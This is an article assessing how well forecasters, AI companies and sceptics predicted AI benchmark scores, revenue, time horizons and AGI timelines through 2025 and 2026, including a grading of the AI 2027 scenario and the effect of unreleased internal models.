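The forecasts of powerful AI are the most ambitious. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was 70% or 80% confident that, within two to four years, AI systems would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including work that takes months. That is a wider window than "early 2027". If the earlier date passes without such a system, he could accurately say that he had also given a later one. OpenAI has more time before its own deadline of March 2028. It could say now which research tasks an automated researcher must complete, how much help people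 may give it, and who will check the results.

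## How well have outside forecasters predicted the next year?

Outside forecasters predicted benchmark scores for 2025 fairly well, but the typical forecaster expected only about half the revenue that AI companies reached. For 2026, many also underestimated benchmark scores, and almost nobody expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem so soon. People who predicted AGI within a year or two overestimated progress.

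### Early contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran a contest to forecast scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Models improved faster on both than the forecasters expected.

Both tests came up again in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to four outcomes that later happened:

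| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts did better on these four questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers. Both groups overestimated progress in at least one technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

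Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend. Many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, on which such rules do well, so this is weaker evidence about AI alone.

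Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, analysed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no overall bias in the forecasts. It also found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead.

### The survey for 2025

In December 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, which made the group more bullish than most.

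The last column of the table shows how often people's 80% intervals contained the result. If they had judged their uncertainty well, the figure would be about 80%.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
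| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except those for Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, because high scores would make their models look dangerous.

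The largest miss was on annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion based on an old figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the survey's figure, but it grew to about 4.8 times the corrected one. The bad starting value and the underestimate of growth contributed almost equally to the error.

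Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. By the usual squared-error measure, these forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill.

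### Extending a trend by a year

A trend can serve as a forecast. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year. GPT-5 is a convenient starting point because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150, and it had the highest score when it was released on 7 August 2025.

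150 + 15.5 = 165.5 on 7 August 2026

The actual record that day was 162.5, held by Claude Fable 5. The projection was 3 points too high, or about ten weeks of progress at that rate. A forecast of no change would have been 12.5 points too low. GPT-6 Astra passed the projected score 27 days later with 166. The size of the error depends partly on the day chosen, because a trend line rises every day but the record changes only when a company releases a new model.

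This example benefits somewhat from hindsight, since the rate Cotra quoted drew on models newer than GPT-5. In her own forecast, made without hindsight, she started from the record at the time, 154, and predicted 169 for the end of 2026. A straight line between those points would have reached just under 164 when Astra came out and scored 166. Epoch AI has since changed the scale, so checking her forecast fairly at the end of the year will require the January score on the new scale.

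Forecasts that extrapolated the trend in time horizons also did well, until METR's tasks became too easy. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for eight hours by mid-2026. At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours by February. At 80%, the best published result in May was only 3 hours 6 minutes, so whether he was right depends on the success rate, which he didn't specify in the prediction.

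Experts expected much slower progress than the trend implied. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected a model to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. Counting from Mythos Preview's announcement in April, that would take until early October 2026 at METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, or until the end of the year at the long-run 196 days. METR calculated both rates for 50% horizons, and Mythos Preview may have been above the trend, but neither is likely to explain a difference of several years.

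### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes step by step how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group has since graded the scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. If an event takes 16 months when the scenario allowed 12, the pace is 75%.

By that measure, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The results varied by subject:

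| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall grade of 65% gives each category equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The grade for time horizons is either 104% or 66%, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and the corrected curve is slower.

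Lifland and Kokotajlo, who did the grading, raised the overall figure to about 75% in July 2026. The next month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Some of that increase came from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had been one of the scenario's clearest misses.

The scenario's largest numerical error was overestimating how quickly AI would become a top concern in polls. It also had China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

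The authors graded their own predictions, but they published their method and a spreadsheet of the results. A pace below 100% is also roughly what they expected, because they wrote the scenario around the most likely date and their median forecasts were later. Lifland's median forecast for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030.

The scenario's later predictions are harder to match. A model run at the scenario's speed projects a time horizon of about three working weeks, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. To reach that from Mythos Preview's result, the horizon would have had to double about every seven weeks since April.

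### Forecasts for 2026

The year is not over, but several forecasts for it have already turned out too low.

| Forecaster | Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), programming | 14% | 33% by early 2026 |
| Todd | FrontierMath | 32% | 94% in September |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | $100 billion in July |
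| Cotra | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | At least $100 billion in July |
| Cotra | Longest 50% time horizon | 24 hours | At least 16 hours in May |
| Todd | Longest 80% time horizon | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May |

The programming forecast failed almost immediately. The panel answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, which the median expert had expected only by the end of 2030. OpenAI had released the model on 11 December, so some panellists were forecasting an ability that a public model already had but that nobody had measured on this test. The result is also less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader of the post pointed out, the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier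 models had solved one each, and three different problems between them.

Todd made his FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, before Epoch AI corrected the test. Models tend to score higher on the corrected version, which accounts for some of the jump from 40% to 94% but can't account for most of the 62-point error in his forecast.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

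Cotra also predicted ten specific achievements, giving about an 80% chance to five easier tasks and 20% to five harder ones. Her August scoring, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), showed uneven progress. She judged that AI had already finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. But she found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party for twenty guests, and AI was still far from organising a wedding. Overall, she thought the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

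Forecasters made their largest errors in research mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Doubters on the panel argued that a Millennium problem can take up a whole career, whereas an Olympiad problem takes an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

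Forecasters had no trend to extend because AI had not yet solved any of these problems. They had to guess how well performance on exam-style benchmarks would carry over to research, and most guessed too low.

Forecasters made smaller errors on adoption. Todd reports that most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters also expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right.

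### Forecasts of AGI

Forecasts of AGI are much harder to score than forecasts of benchmarks or revenue, because forecasters mean different things by the term. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected the system in 2050.

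The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether this prediction can be scored, points out that the report doesn't define AGI. This is unusual for the report, which has graded its own predictions every year since 2018. By its own count, 33 of 69 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not. Only two of the latest ten came true, while five partly did and three did not.

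Confident short-term claims about AGI and mass automation have a poor record. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collected public predictions, and most of those due in 2025 had overestimated AI. One social media user predicted that an improved version of the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge, but the best score was about 37%.

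Taylor finds mostly overestimates and Todd mostly underestimates, probably because their samples differ. Taylor collected remarks that people chose to make, and people who expect little to happen rarely say so. Todd relied largely on surveys that asked everyone the same questions.

Short-term accuracy doesn't show whose view of AGI is right. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The 2022 tournament also found no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

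### Have sceptics done better?

Under the rules used for companies' predictions, a claim that something won't happen counts as correct if the deadline passes without it. This gives sceptics an advantage, because most ambitious things don't happen in any given year.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the difficult tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. Taylor marks this prediction correct, and thinks AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task.

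Marcus was wrong about mathematics. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Todd dates the forecast to July and reports that Marcus called it "pure fantasy". AI agents settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions in the summer of 2026, and the Navier–Stokes solution followed in September. Schmidt's forecast came true on time or a couple of months late, depending on what counts as world-class.

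The statistician Nate Silver underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, quote him as expecting AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By July 2026, several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The very best human forecasters may still be slightly ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters by a tiny, statistically insignificant margin, but four of the professionals individually beat every AI.

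More moderate sceptics have a mixed record too. *AI Forecasting*, a newsletter's summary of predictions for 2026, lists the journalist Timothy B. Lee's 90% odds that American economic growth would stay below 3.5%, which can't be judged yet. He also expected Anthropic's revenue to reach $15 billion. By September, the company was earning that much in less than three months. Marcus's prediction that household robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026 also can't be judged until the year ends in a few weeks.

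### How the release gap affects the score

The release gap matters less when a question compares public models with later public models. If companies release every model two months after staff start using it, public models are always two months behind internal ones but still gain a year of progress each year. A forecast that ignores the gap goes wrong if the gap changes or if the question compares an internal model with a public one.

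This table assumes that internal models improve by 14 ECI points a year:

| Starting score | Final score | Progress counted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, two months behind | Public model, two months behind | 12 months | 14 points |
| Public model, two months behind | Public model, five months behind | 9 months | 10.5 points |
| Public model, two months behind | Internal model | 14 months | 16.3 points |
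| Internal model | Public model, two months behind | 10 months | 11.7 points |

AI Digest's FrontierMath question was similar to the last case. The 24% score that people saw after o3's announcement came from OpenAI's own test of an unreleased model, but the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores.

OpenAI's preview of o3 on 20 December 2024, while the survey was open, also shows how not knowing about internal models can make outsiders' forecasts less accurate. Before the preview, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. Cotra had submitted her answers a week before the preview, and FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which she clearly underestimated progress. OpenAI almost certainly had o3 by then, so she was partly forecasting something that had already happened.

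The wording of a question can also change the date it resolves by months. OpenAI's unreleased Olympiad model reached gold-medal standard about four months before people could download a comparable one. The systems that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis that November were also unreleased. A question about what "AI" can do would count those results immediately, while one about models that anyone can use might still be open. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question requires a "commercially available" system, so if a company built AGI and kept it for its own research, it would not count until the company sold it.

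*AI 2027* has the opposite problem because much of it concerns what a company does with its internal models, which outsiders can't easily check. In August its authors began to estimate separately how much public and internal models speed up AI research, having previously used one figure for both, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Based on the scenario, a reader of the first grading had expected companies to keep their best coding agents private for at least four months, but guessed that the real lag was about one month. If that guess is right, the scenario overestimated how long companies would keep these agents private, even where it was right about the technology.
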